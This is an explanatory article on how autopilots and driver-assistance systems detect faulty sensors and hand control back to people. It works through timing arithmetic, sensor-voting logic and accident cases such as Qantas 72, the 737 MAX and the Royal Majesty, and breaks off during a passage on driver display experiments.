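# When automation disengages because its sensors disagree: how the design of the hand-back sets the time a person has to react

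## What is a hand-back, and which stretches of time make it up?

Many autopilots and driver-assistance systems return control to a person when their sensors fail, give conflicting readings or can no longer detect their surroundings well enough. The hand-back is the period from the first sign of trouble until the person has the car or aircraft under stable manual control.

Hand-backs differ greatly in how much time they leave the driver. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the numbered levels of automation that carmakers use, gives two contrasting examples. In one, a camera fails and the car can no longer detect lane markings reliably. A message appears on the console, the steering support stops at the same moment, and the driver has to steer immediately. In the other, a radar fails in a more capable car, which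 issues a takeover request (a signal to resume control) and keeps driving at reduced speed for several seconds. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs cars of this more capable kind, normally requires the system to keep driving for at least ten seconds after the request before it may begin stopping the car if the driver hasn't responded.

Both cars lost one sensor. One driver got several seconds and the other got none, because engineers had designed the two hand-backs differently.

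### What the automation does and what the person owes it

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that can drive itself wherever a person could). A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, and the car with the failed camera belongs here. Level 2, or partial automation, controls both, but the driver still has to watch the road, respond to whatever the system misses and take over at once when necessary. The level stays the same even if the driver stops watching, because SAE defines the driver's role by the system's design, not by what the driver is actually doing. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers partial automation, also holds the driver responsible throughout. The system does take over the physical work of driving, though, and the driver has to take it back at some point.

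Level 3, or conditional automation, performs the whole driving task under set conditions, such as in a motorway traffic jam. The person may look away but must remain able to answer a takeover request. SAE International calls this being "receptive" and distinguishes it from monitoring by comparing it to noticing a fire alarm without having been watching it. The person must also respond to failures that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a burst tyre, even if no request comes. United Nations Regulation No. 157 requires the car to check that somebody is there to respond. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second, or unbuckles the belt, the car must issue a takeover request. From Level 4 upwards, the system has to be able to reach a safe stop without help, so nobody's safety should depend on a hand-back.

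Aircraft autopilots do not fit this scale neatly. An airliner's autopilot holds a height and heading or follows a programmed route, and it can land the aircraft on suitable runways. A separate autothrottle usually manages engine power. The pilots choose the targets, watch the instruments, talk to air traffic control and decide what to do about weather. They must also be ready to fly by hand. Their duty resembles that of a Level 2 driver, but an aircraft in cruise usually has far more empty space around it than a car, and it cannot pull over. When the autopilot disconnects, an alarm sounds and a pilot has to fly.

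### Degraded sensing, warning, disengagement, fallback

People often run these four together, and accounts of accidents become hard to follow when they do.

Degraded sensing is a condition in which the sensors still deliver data, but the data are less reliable than the system needs, as when a camera faces low sun. It does not always lead to a hand-back. SAE International describes a Level 3 feature that handles a short stretch of faded lane lines by using its map and following the car in front, and issues a takeover request only when the lines stay faint for longer. The system may also fail to detect that its sensing is degraded. United Nations Regulation No 171 lets a manufacturer declare limits that its system cannot detect, provided the manufacturer can justify why this does not make the system unsafe. NHTSA, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has identified crashes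 in which Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a partial automation system, either did not detect its degraded state or alerted the driver too late.

A warning is a signal to the person. It may be unrelated to the sensors that monitor the road, because many alerts in partial automation concern the driver's hands or eyes. Disengagement is the moment the automation stops controlling the vehicle. It can happen after a warning, at the same time as one, or without one, and the driver often causes it by pressing the brake or a button.

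Fallback to a simpler mode means that part of the automation goes and the rest carries on. A Level 2 car that loses its steering support but still controls its speed has dropped, for the time being, to Level 1. An autopilot may likewise stop following a programmed route and simply hold a heading. A partial loss of this sort is probably easier to overlook than a complete one, because the machine is still doing something. Regulation No 171 permits it after a failure, on condition that the car shows the driver which functions remain. The rule for conditional automation is stricter. Once a system under United Nations Regulation No. 157 switches off, no other function that continuously steers or controls speed may take over automatically. Emergency braking stays on, and a steering aid may fade out gradually while the driver gets used to the wheel again. (SAE International uses "fallback" in another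 sense, for the act of taking over the driving, or bringing the car to a safe stop, after a failure.)

### The timeline

A hand-back consists of eight moments. The sensing worsens, the system detects this, it decides whether to continue, it alerts the person, it releases control, the person makes a first input, and control becomes stable. The eighth moment is the safety limit, the last point at which a person in control can still prevent the crash. Ideally it comes after the other seven, but the order can vary. In the car with the failed camera, the alert and release coincide, and drivers who are watching the road may act before the system has detected anything.

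Regulators have begun to ask about each of the stretches between these moments. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, concerns how "Full Self-Driving" handles glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA asked for the time from when such a condition first comes into view until the system detects it, from detection to the decision to stay engaged or disengage, from detection to any alert, and from alert to disengagement. Two of those intervals start at detection, so they can overlap, and a system that warns the driver while it is still deciding gives them extra seconds without better sensors.

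The basic relation is a subtraction:

**Available time = time from the onset of the problem to the safety limit − time spent on detection, decision and alerting**

If a system decides and alerts at the same time, the overlap counts only once. The time required is how long the person takes to respond, understand the situation and get the vehicle under stable control. A hand-back fails when the time required exceeds the time available.

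In an invented example, a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry 375 metres ahead when mud splashes over its camera. Hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared, would stop the car in 75 metres. The driver must therefore be braking hard by the time the car has covered 300 metres, which takes ten seconds.

| Moment | Time since the mud |
|---|---|
| Mud covers the camera | 0 s |
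| The system detects the loss | 3 s |
| The system decides to disengage | 4 s |
| The alert sounds and the system releases control | 5 s |
| The driver makes a first input, a small steering correction | 8 s |
| Safety limit | 10 s |
| The driver has seen the lorry and brakes hard | 11 s |

The driver needs six seconds but has only five. Braking one second late leaves 30 metres less to stop in, so the car hits the lorry at about 68 km/h. If the system had detected the mud after one second instead of three, the driver would have had seven seconds and, with the same reactions, would have stopped in time.

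The subtraction assumes that the person first learns of the trouble from the alert, but a driver who is supervising properly may see the mud land, or notice the lorry, and start reacting before the system does. It also treats the time required as fixed. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on takeovers, links short deadlines to quicker responses but also to worse driving afterwards.

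### Time budget, takeover buffer and available time

Research on conditional automation has its own vocabulary for the later part of the timeline. *Takeover time* runs from the takeover request to the person's first deliberate control input. The *time budget* runs from the request to the point where the automation stops or reaches its limit. Liang and colleagues connect the two with a sum:

**Time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer**

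The *takeover buffer* is the part of the budget left for understanding and resolving the situation once the person has begun to act. Liang and colleagues say a designer should set it in advance and add it to a prediction of how long the particular driver will take. Earlier researchers mostly measured the remainder afterwards to see whether the budget had been enough. The arithmetic is the same, but setting the buffer beforehand lets the designer make it large enough to allow for errors in the prediction. In the budgets that a set of earlier studies recommended, Liang and colleagues put the average buffer at six seconds, more than twice the average takeover time.

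The time budget can be measured to the end of automated control or to the system's limit. In a Level 3 car that works as intended, these two moments are close together because the car requests a takeover early and keeps driving. When a system alerts the driver and disengages at the same instant, they are no longer close together. For the driver with the muddy camera, the time budget measured to the end of automated control is zero, but the available time is still five seconds because the car is still five seconds from the lorry.

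Those five seconds are worse than a true five-second time budget, because nothing steers the car until the driver does. The release can even bring the safety limit closer. Suppose the same car is in a bend with a radius of 500 metres when its steering support stops and the wheels straighten. Without the sideways acceleration of 1.8 metres per second squared that it needs to follow the bend, the car drifts a metre towards the outside in roughly one second. Most lanes leave only about a metre to spare, so the driver now has about one second before the car reaches the edge of the lane, rather than the five seconds set by the lorry.

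When the automation requests a takeover early and keeps driving in the meantime, the person learns of the problem sooner, and the loss of automated control does not become a second emergency on top of the first.

### A first touch is not yet control

Studies end takeover time at different points. The international standard ISO 21959 ends it at "the start of manual driving", which Liang and colleagues found researchers interpret in two ways. Some end it when the person is physically ready, for instance with hands back on the wheel. Others end it at the first conscious input, which studies commonly detect when the steering wheel has turned more than two degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10 per cent of its travel. Liang and colleagues chose the second interpretation, partly because experiments have found that the time to get physically ready hardly changes between situations and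 may be largely reflex. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) extends takeover time to the first stable steering. A takeover time of three seconds could therefore end at any of these three points, so comparisons between studies need some care.

Even the latest of these end points may come well before the person is driving normally again. *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024) measured how steadily people drove in the 30 seconds after automation ended, citing earlier work in which control took up to 40 seconds to stabilise.

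Evidence from real roads is consistent with this. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from Level 2 systems and reviewed 6,206 in which the car was simply keeping its lane or following traffic. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged in 65.6 per cent of cases, typically by less than a tenth of a second. Wang and Zhou also examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation stopped. In 78.5 per cent of these, time-to-collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The conflicts took a median of about two seconds to clear, and roughly a quarter had not cleared after five.

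The reason is partly mechanical. If a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time-to-collision is four seconds. By Wang and Zhou's equation, that figure starts to rise only when the car slows, relative to the one in front, by more than the closing speed squared divided by the gap, which here is 2.5 metres per second squared. Light braking does not achieve that. But a falling time-to-collision does not prove that the driver botched the takeover, because steady braking at half that rate would just avoid contact. Drivers also tend to take over when the situation is already getting worse, so it is likely to be worse afterwards however well they respond. These drivers mostly chose when to take over, without a takeover request, so the recordings provide little evidence of how people cope when a system chooses the moment. They do show that the danger often peaks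 after the person has taken over.

Under United Nations Regulation No. 157, gripping the steering wheel during a takeover request ends the automation only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, from a gaze towards the road or mirrors or from head movement. Otherwise, the driver has to keep hands on the wheel and steer, brake or accelerate firmly enough to override the system, or deliberately switch it off. In partial automation, a hand on the wheel can be enough to satisfy a hands-on request, although the car has to check separately where the driver is looking.

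## How does a system decide that its sensors cannot be trusted?

Detecting a bad sensor can use up much of the time before the safety limit, because many broken sensors keep sending believable numbers.

Some faults, such as a broken wire, are easy to find because the receiving electronics detect the dead circuit and mark the data as invalid. A bent or badly calibrated sensor is harder to catch because it sends a normal signal that carries a wrong number. The FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, calls such data "valid erroneous". To catch the error, the system has to compare the number with another sensor's reading or with a prediction of what the sensor should read.

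### Two readings, or three

With two sensors, a computer can subtract one reading from the other. A large difference shows that at least one sensor is wrong, but it does not show which one.

A third sensor makes a vote possible. Engineers often use the median, the middle of the three values, because a single wild reading can barely move it. Suppose an aircraft's three airspeed sensors read 272, 275 and 140 knots. The average is 229 knots, which matches none of the readings. The median is 272. The computer then compares each reading with the median, and the differences are 0, 3 and 132 knots. If the limit is 20 knots, the computer rejects the sensor that reads 140 and uses the average of the other two.

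| Situation | Readings (knots) | Response | Speed used (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors healthy | 272, 275, 273 | Take the median | 273 |
| One sensor fails | 272, 275, 140 | Take the median, then reject the outlier | 272, then 273.5 |
| The remaining two diverge | 272, 215 | No majority | None |

The last row shows when a hand-back begins. One of the two remaining sensors is probably wrong, but the system cannot tell which from the readings alone, and averaging them would guarantee a moderate error. The system has to release control or find another source, such as satellite speed corrected for wind. On the Airbus A330, the flight computers reject both readings at this point and continue with fewer automatic protections. Air France 447 lost its autopilot in much this way in 2009, after ice blocked its airspeed probes.

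### How long to wait before acting

Working sensors rarely agree exactly, because differences in position, gusts, vibration and manufacturing tolerances all make their readings differ. The system therefore needs a threshold, the largest difference it will accept, and a persistence timer, which sets how long the difference must stay above that threshold before the system acts.

Suppose a computer compares two healthy sensors 25 times a second, and random noise pushes the difference over the threshold once in every 1,000 comparisons. Without a timer, the computer would raise a false alarm about 90 times an hour. If the difference has to last a full second, 25 comparisons in a row must fail, which random noise will practically never cause. The timer helps little with real disturbances that last longer, such as the change in airflow over the sensors for as long as an aircraft flies slightly sideways.

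Both settings cost time. For an error that grows steadily, the delay is:

**Detection delay = threshold ÷ rate of drift + confirmation time**

If ice slowly blocks a probe and the error grows by 2 knots a second, the error takes ten seconds to cross a 20-knot threshold, and a one-second confirmation timer brings the total to eleven. Halving the threshold saves five seconds but lets more gusts trigger a disengagement. When a large error appears suddenly, the confirmation time is the only delay. An error that stays below the threshold is never detected.

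A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres for every second the system spends confirming a sensor fault, and for the driver with the muddy camera, two seconds of detection time decided the outcome. But a system that reacts to every brief disagreement also causes harm, because each false disengagement makes someone take over for no reason, possibly in the middle of a bend.

The system can limit the damage by doing something safe while the timer runs. Using the median does this automatically, because it excludes the outlier from the start. The system can also hold the last good value for a moment. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on Qantas flight 72, shows how holding the last value can go wrong.

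The Qantas aircraft was an A330 with three units supplying air data, including the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The flight computers compared the three values 25 times a second. If one differed from the median by more than a set amount for over a second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. According to the ATSB, the rejection itself produced no warning, so an aircraft could be down to two sources without the crew knowing.

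On 7 October 2008, as the aircraft cruised at 37,000 feet, one unit began sending brief false values among correct ones. The autopilot disconnected because the units' data no longer matched, and the captain flew by hand. Two minutes later the flight computers, which still accepted angle-of-attack data from the faulty unit, pitched the aircraft down, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

The false readings showed an angle of 50.6 degrees when the true one was about 2.3. Each spike lasted less than a second, so the timer never ran out. After the first spike, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted one fresh sample without checking it against the median. A second spike arrived at that moment. The computers averaged it with a correct reading, got about 26 degrees, treated this as an approaching stall and moved the elevators ten degrees to push the nose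 down. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's stick did not affect the aircraft's pitch.

Airbus had added the 1.2-second hold to solve a different voting problem. Two of the three angle-of-attack sensors sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. On a test flight of the related A340 in December 1991, both temporarily gave wrong values, and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the left. The redesign fixed that problem but let through spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus told the ATSB that it knew of no other such pitch-down in more than 28 million flying hours. After the accident, Airbus removed the hold and, according to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, added a check that rejects a source whose readings oscillate.

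### Checking a reading against a prediction

A system can also check whether a reading is physically possible. An airliner in cruise cannot lose 30 knots in a second, because that would take a deceleration of about one and a half times gravity. If the A330's voted airspeed falls that fast, the flight computers switch to a more basic mode even when the sensors agree. Ice can block several probes at once, and comparing their readings may then fail to reveal the fault.

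More elaborate checks use a model to calculate what a sensor should read. The gap between the measured and the predicted value is called a residual, and the system applies a threshold and a timer to it as it would to the gap between two sensors. For an aircraft with level wings in air that is not rising or sinking:

**Angle of attack ≈ pitch angle − flight-path angle**

If the nose points up by 10 degrees and the aircraft climbs at 6 degrees, the angle of attack should be about 4 degrees, so a sensor that reads 12 is suspect. But a strong updraught changes the true angle of attack without changing the pitch, and a simple model will then wrongly flag a working sensor. The prediction also depends on other sensors, so their errors make it less accurate.

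### Two wrong sensors can outvote the right one

A vote works when sensors fail one at a time. In its safety assessment of the A330 and A340, Airbus recognized that two wrong sources could outvote the correct one. It used the equipment makers' failure analyses to calculate the probability as less than one in a billion per flight hour. Such a small number can result from multiplying the probabilities of independent failures. If each of two units fails independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This multiplication is not valid when one event can disable both units, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

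Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea off Perpignan in southern France, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French investigation, workers had rinsed the aircraft three days before the flight without properly covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into at least two of the three sensors and froze at high altitude. One stuck at 4.2 degrees and the other at 3.7, both normal values for cruise, so for a time nothing looked wrong.

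The crew were checking the leased aircraft before returning it to its owner. One check was to slow down until the automatic stall protections came on. The captain kept pulling back, but the protections never activated, because the frozen sensors still showed a cruise angle. Meanwhile the automatic trim moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. The third sensor, which was still moving, set off the stall warning when the nose was at 18.6 degrees and the speed was down to 99 knots, 62 seconds before the recordings end.

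A vote among angle-of-attack readings of 4.2 degrees, 3.7 degrees and a much higher number would treat the high reading as faulty, although it was the correct one. Comparing the readings with the aircraft's pitch could have exposed the two wrong ones. If the angle of attack had really been 4.2 degrees, the aircraft would have been climbing at an angle of more than 14 degrees, or roughly 2,500 feet a minute, while flying slowly enough to stall. The altimeters would have shown whether it was climbing that fast.

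The crew also had no training for such flights, and they began the low-speed check at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus's manual sets a minimum of 10,000. Because of the sensor failure, the flight control system switched during the upset to a mode without automatic trim and displayed a message to trim by hand. The captain did not do so, and even with the stick fully forward he could not bring the nose down against the trim and the engines' thrust.

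The same kind of fault can push an aircraft the other way. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* describes a flight on which the captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to keep altitude. The crew contacted the airline's technicians at 08:11, and at 08:52 a technician suggested that two angle-of-attack sensors might have frozen at too high a value. By then the crew had checked the airspeed, restarted two computers and switched off the one air data unit that was probably right. People looking for the odd one out can make the same mistake as the voting software and reject a correct sensor because the faulty ones agree.

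The US Department of Transportation has since issued a rule requiring operators of A320-family aircraft to fit flight control computers that are better at detecting blocked angle-of-attack sensors, including when several are blocked at once.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: one bad altimeter

A system can also act on one faulty sensor without comparing its reading with anything else. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam on autopilot at about 1,950 feet when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground with radio waves, showed −8 feet. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the autothrottle reduced thrust as if the aircraft were about to touch down. It had entered a mode that, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, normally starts only below 27 feet.

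The autopilot kept following the approach path to the runway. In the words of Dekker (2023), a study of the human factors in the accident, the autothrottle "was trying to land; the autopilot was trying to fly". With the engines at idle, the autopilot could hold the path only by raising the nose, and the aircraft slowed. Dekker notes that the pilots already knew the left altimeter was giving trouble. But no light, flag or warning told them that the autothrottle was using it, and their in-flight manuals had no procedure for such a fault.

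In the AeroSafety World (2010) timeline, the throttles were at idle by 10:24:23. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at 10:25:47, when the aircraft was at 460 feet. The crew therefore had at least 84 seconds in which adding thrust would have solved the problem, but they got no unmistakable alarm until the stick shaker started. The crash killed nine people and injured 120.

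During those 84 seconds, part of the automation had stopped controlling the speed while appearing to work. Nothing disengaged, and nobody was asked to take over. Comparing the reading with the other radio altimeter, or even with the ordinary pressure altimeter, would have shown that it was nonsense. If the system had then released the throttles and sounded an alarm, the pilots would have had most of the 84 seconds to react.

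### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser to bring the nose down. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, so it was not an autopilot, but pilots still had to step in if it activated wrongly. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used one at a time and did not compare them.

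Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full movement took a little over nine seconds. If the pilots stopped the movement with the trim switches and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds later.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The left sensor was a replacement, and the FAA (2021) cites the Indonesian investigators' finding that an earlier repair had left it miscalibrated. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees higher than the right. The aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

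In both aircraft, subtracting one sensor's reading from the other's would have revealed the conflict. The 737 MAX had an alert for disagreement between its two sensors. Boeing had meant the alert to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator.

In its safety assessment, Boeing classed mistaken activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic", largely because it expected the pilots to deal with it. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser movement and take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls. If the movement continued, they would follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. The NTSB gives no figure in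 seconds for "immediate".

In the recordings from the Ethiopian flight, the first automatic movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to trim against it about three seconds after it stopped, or roughly 12 seconds after it started. His correction was only partial. He may well have been pulling on the column before then, but prompt trimming was supposed to relieve the force on the column.

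The NTSB mainly criticised Boeing's simulator tests, which moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but didn't simulate the sensor failure behind the movement, so the pilots didn't face the other effects of a bad sensor. On the real flights, the captain's stick shaker, which warns of a stall, went off at take-off and kept going, while alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to pick out one problem from several before they could act, whereas the tests had measured only how pilots responded to a problem already isolated for them. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

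Some evidence supports Boeing's view that pilots could handle the fault. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor error and alerts. They switched off the electric trim only after several automatic movements, and the problem returned almost at once when the captain switched it back on, but they landed safely. Their success shows that the task was possible, but the claim in the safety assessment was stronger.

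In the redesigned MCAS, each flight control computer compares the readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computer disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. The pilots don't have to do anything immediately. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The errors on the two accident flights were about four and eleven times that threshold.

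When the sensors are close enough to pass this test, the computer takes the median of the two readings and its own previous result. If the previous result was 3 degrees and the sensors now read 4 and 8, it uses 4, which reduces the effect of a reading that jumps about. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the software limits the total movement so that the pilots can always hold the nose up with the column alone. That limit matters because if the electronics detect that one sensor's circuit has failed, MCAS continues on the other sensor with nothing to check it against.

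The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made the redesign compulsory. Several people who commented on the draft, including families of those killed on flight 302, objected to the design of MCAS and wanted it to remain available after a failure. The FAA answered that the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS, so the function may shut off after a single fault. Two sensors are enough to trigger that shutoff, since the computer only has to detect that something is wrong. A function that the aircraft cannot do without must keep working after the fault, so it needs a way to identify which sensor is right.

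Boeing originally relied on the pilots to make up for the lack of a comparison between sensors. With the comparison in place, the FAA concluded that no failure of the trim system required the pilots to act immediately.

### Cars that see only with cameras

Designers of automated cars face a similar choice. A camera-based system can estimate its own visibility with a neural network, a program that learns to score new images from examples that engineers have labelled clear, foggy, dirty or dazzled by sun. The car then applies a threshold and a timer to the score. The trade-off is harsh because the car makes so many judgements. An estimator that wrongly reports bad visibility in one second out of 10,000 would raise a false alarm about every three hours of driving.

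An estimator of this kind also has to assess the camera from the camera's own images. An empty road can look much like a road where fog hides a stopped car. Comparing each image with what the estimator predicted helps somewhat. If the car ahead suddenly vanishes from the image without changing lanes, the image is probably at fault. But this check works only for objects the camera has already detected.

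Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that Tesla developed a system for detecting degraded camera vision as part of the change. NHTSA is investigating late or missing alerts from that system. Tesla has said publicly that its newer way of processing the camera signal, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

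Tesla argues against using radar because conflicting data add ambiguity. If the radar reports an obstacle and the camera shows a clear road, the car must decide which to follow, and a wrong choice can mean braking hard unnecessarily on a motorway. Radar measures distance and closing speed well but gives a coarse picture of shape and position, and it can mistake a bridge or a metal sign for something in the road. Radar and camera will therefore often disagree when both are working normally, which makes the problem worse than in an aircraft with three similar airspeed probes.

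Suppose, for illustration, that camera and radar each miss 1 per cent of obstacles and each report a phantom obstacle once every 1,000 kilometres, and that their errors are unrelated. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 0.01 per cent of real obstacles but brakes for phantoms twice every 1,000 kilometres. If it waits for both to agree, it almost never brakes for a phantom but misses about 2 per cent of real obstacles, twice as many as with the camera alone. This supports Tesla's claim that a second sensor can make matters worse if the car combines the two badly.

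A car with only one kind of sensor has no independent measurement to check its readings against. Several cameras with overlapping views can reveal a dirty lens or a broken camera, but low sun or fog can degrade all the cameras that face the same way. This is a common-cause failure, like the water in the Perpignan sensors, and adding cameras does not remove it. Radar is largely immune to glare and fog, so its errors are much less likely to coincide with the cameras'.

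The reply seems stronger on the question of when to warn the driver. A conflict between camera and radar is useful even if the car cannot tell which is right, because the car can slow gently and ask the driver to look at the road while it keeps steering, rather than brake hard or disengage at once. Nobody has shown that radar would have prevented the crashes under investigation, since otherwise identical cars with and without it have not been compared in those conditions. A conflict warning would also have to be rare enough for drivers to take it seriously, which is difficult when the two sensors often disagree for harmless reasons.

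## How does a system tell the person that its sensing is getting worse?

Detecting a bad sensor helps only if the person learns about it in time to act. A signal can convey that something is wrong, what is wrong, what to do and how much time is left, but few signals convey all four.

| Signal | Something is wrong | What is wrong | What to do | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | No | No | No | No |
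| Small status change | Only if the person looks | Sometimes | No | No |
| Continuous display of reliability | Yes, gradually | Sometimes | No | Roughly |
| Staged warning | Yes, early | Often | Watch first, act later | Roughly |
| Takeover request | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Alarm as control is released | Yes | Rarely | Yes | None |

The first five rows run roughly from the least to the most informative. The alarm in the last row is hard to miss, but it comes too late to leave any time budget.

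When a system fails without a signal, which researchers call a silent failure, the person has to notice the trouble from the road or the instruments. The pilots of Turkish Airlines 1951 had to do this when the autothrottle cut the power, and NHTSA is asking about late or missing visibility warnings in Teslas. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a lane-keeping system failed silently. Drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more often. A louder alarm would not have helped them, because a system cannot warn of a failure it has not detected.

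### The *Royal Majesty*

A small status change can be almost as useless as no warning. On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with its autopilot taking the ship's position from a GPS receiver. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed. This method doesn't account for wind or current, and an east-north-easterly wind was slowly pushing the ship off its route.

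The receiver signalled the change in four ways:

- It chirped for one second, much like a wristwatch.
- It showed "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite position, and "DR", for dead reckoning, in very small letters on its screen.
- It marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid.
- It closed a switch that could set off an external alarm.

None of these warnings got the crew's attention. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officers probably could not hear the chirp. The manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read the "invalid" mark, because its engineers expected a GPS receiver with no satellite signal to send blank or unchanging positions. The installer had not connected an alarm to the switch.

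The autopilot had a loud alarm for bad GPS data, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. But once the GPS receiver was using dead reckoning too, both devices were working from the same compass and speed log. They calculated practically the same position, so the alarm stayed silent even though both were wrong.

The officers knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant. Every hour they read the ship's coordinates off the GPS screen to plot them on a chart, yet all of them testified that they had not seen the two messages on this voyage. They had often seen them on earlier voyages, when reception dropped out for a few minutes and the loud alarm usually sounded as well. The NTSB suggested that the officers may have learned to pay little attention to the messages. They relied instead on the alarm, which was only a backup, and this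 worked until a fault occurred that the alarm could not detect.

The ship ran aground near Nantucket at 22:25 on 10 June, 17 nautical miles off its route. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB says the crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours, although the times it gives for the cable fault and the grounding are about 33 and a half hours apart.

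The error grew by only about half a mile an hour, so there was plenty of time to catch it. The bridge had a second receiver, a Loran-C set, which calculates position from radio stations on land and was apparently working throughout. In the open sea near Bermuda, the officers expected the two receivers to differ by up to a mile. At that rate of drift, an alarm set to sound when they differed by two miles would have sounded after about four hours, leaving more than 29 hours to correct the course.

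The NTSB blamed the crew as well as the equipment. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar and assumed, without confirming it by eye, that it marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The second officer told the master he had seen the next buoy when he had not. He also took no action when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water dead ahead. The officers trusted the electronic map, which showed the ship exactly on its planned track. The NTSB called this "sailing the map display". A depth alarm might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but somebody had left it at zero, the setting for harbour, instead of the usual three metres.

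The NTSB recommended alarms that sound continuously until somebody silences them. Such an alarm would have alerted the crew soon after they left Bermuda. But on a ship whose GPS often dropped out for a few minutes, it would also have sounded for many harmless interruptions, and the officers might have learned to silence it without looking. A persistence timer could have reduced that problem. An alarm that sounded only after 15 minutes without satellites would have stayed silent during most of the brief dropouts and still given the crew about 33 hours to react.

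### Showing how well the system is coping

A continuous display is meant to inform the person before anything has failed. Three driving-simulator experiments did much to establish this idea in cars. Beller and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed some drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation then failed, these drivers kept a larger margin before a collision than drivers without the symbol.

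Helldin and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, tested 59 drivers in simulated snow. One group saw a display showing how well the car could cope with the conditions. Those drivers trusted the car less than the others did and took over faster when they needed to, although they spent more time looking away from the road.

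Kunze and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, used a stylised heartbeat and a number to show the automation's uncertainty. The display led to safer takeovers, but it increased drivers' workload and interfered with their other task. A driver has to keep looking at a visual display to benefit from it, and each look takes attention from something else.

These displays also rely on the system's estimate of its own uncertainty, which is unreliable if the system has missed a hazard altogether. Wang and colleagues tested a display that avoids this problem by drawing coloured boxes, over the driver's view of the road, around the pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs the car has detected. If a pedestrian had no box, the driver could tell that the car had probably missed them. A second version drew the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, and a third combined the path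 with the boxes.

The experiment put 48 drivers in a simulated city, 12 with each version of the display and 12 with no display. Half of each group drove by day and half by night. Each driver faced six silent failures, in which the car gave no alarm. In one example, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car that the driver could see in advance. Drivers had to spot the missing box, a path that ran through the hazard, or the hazard itself.

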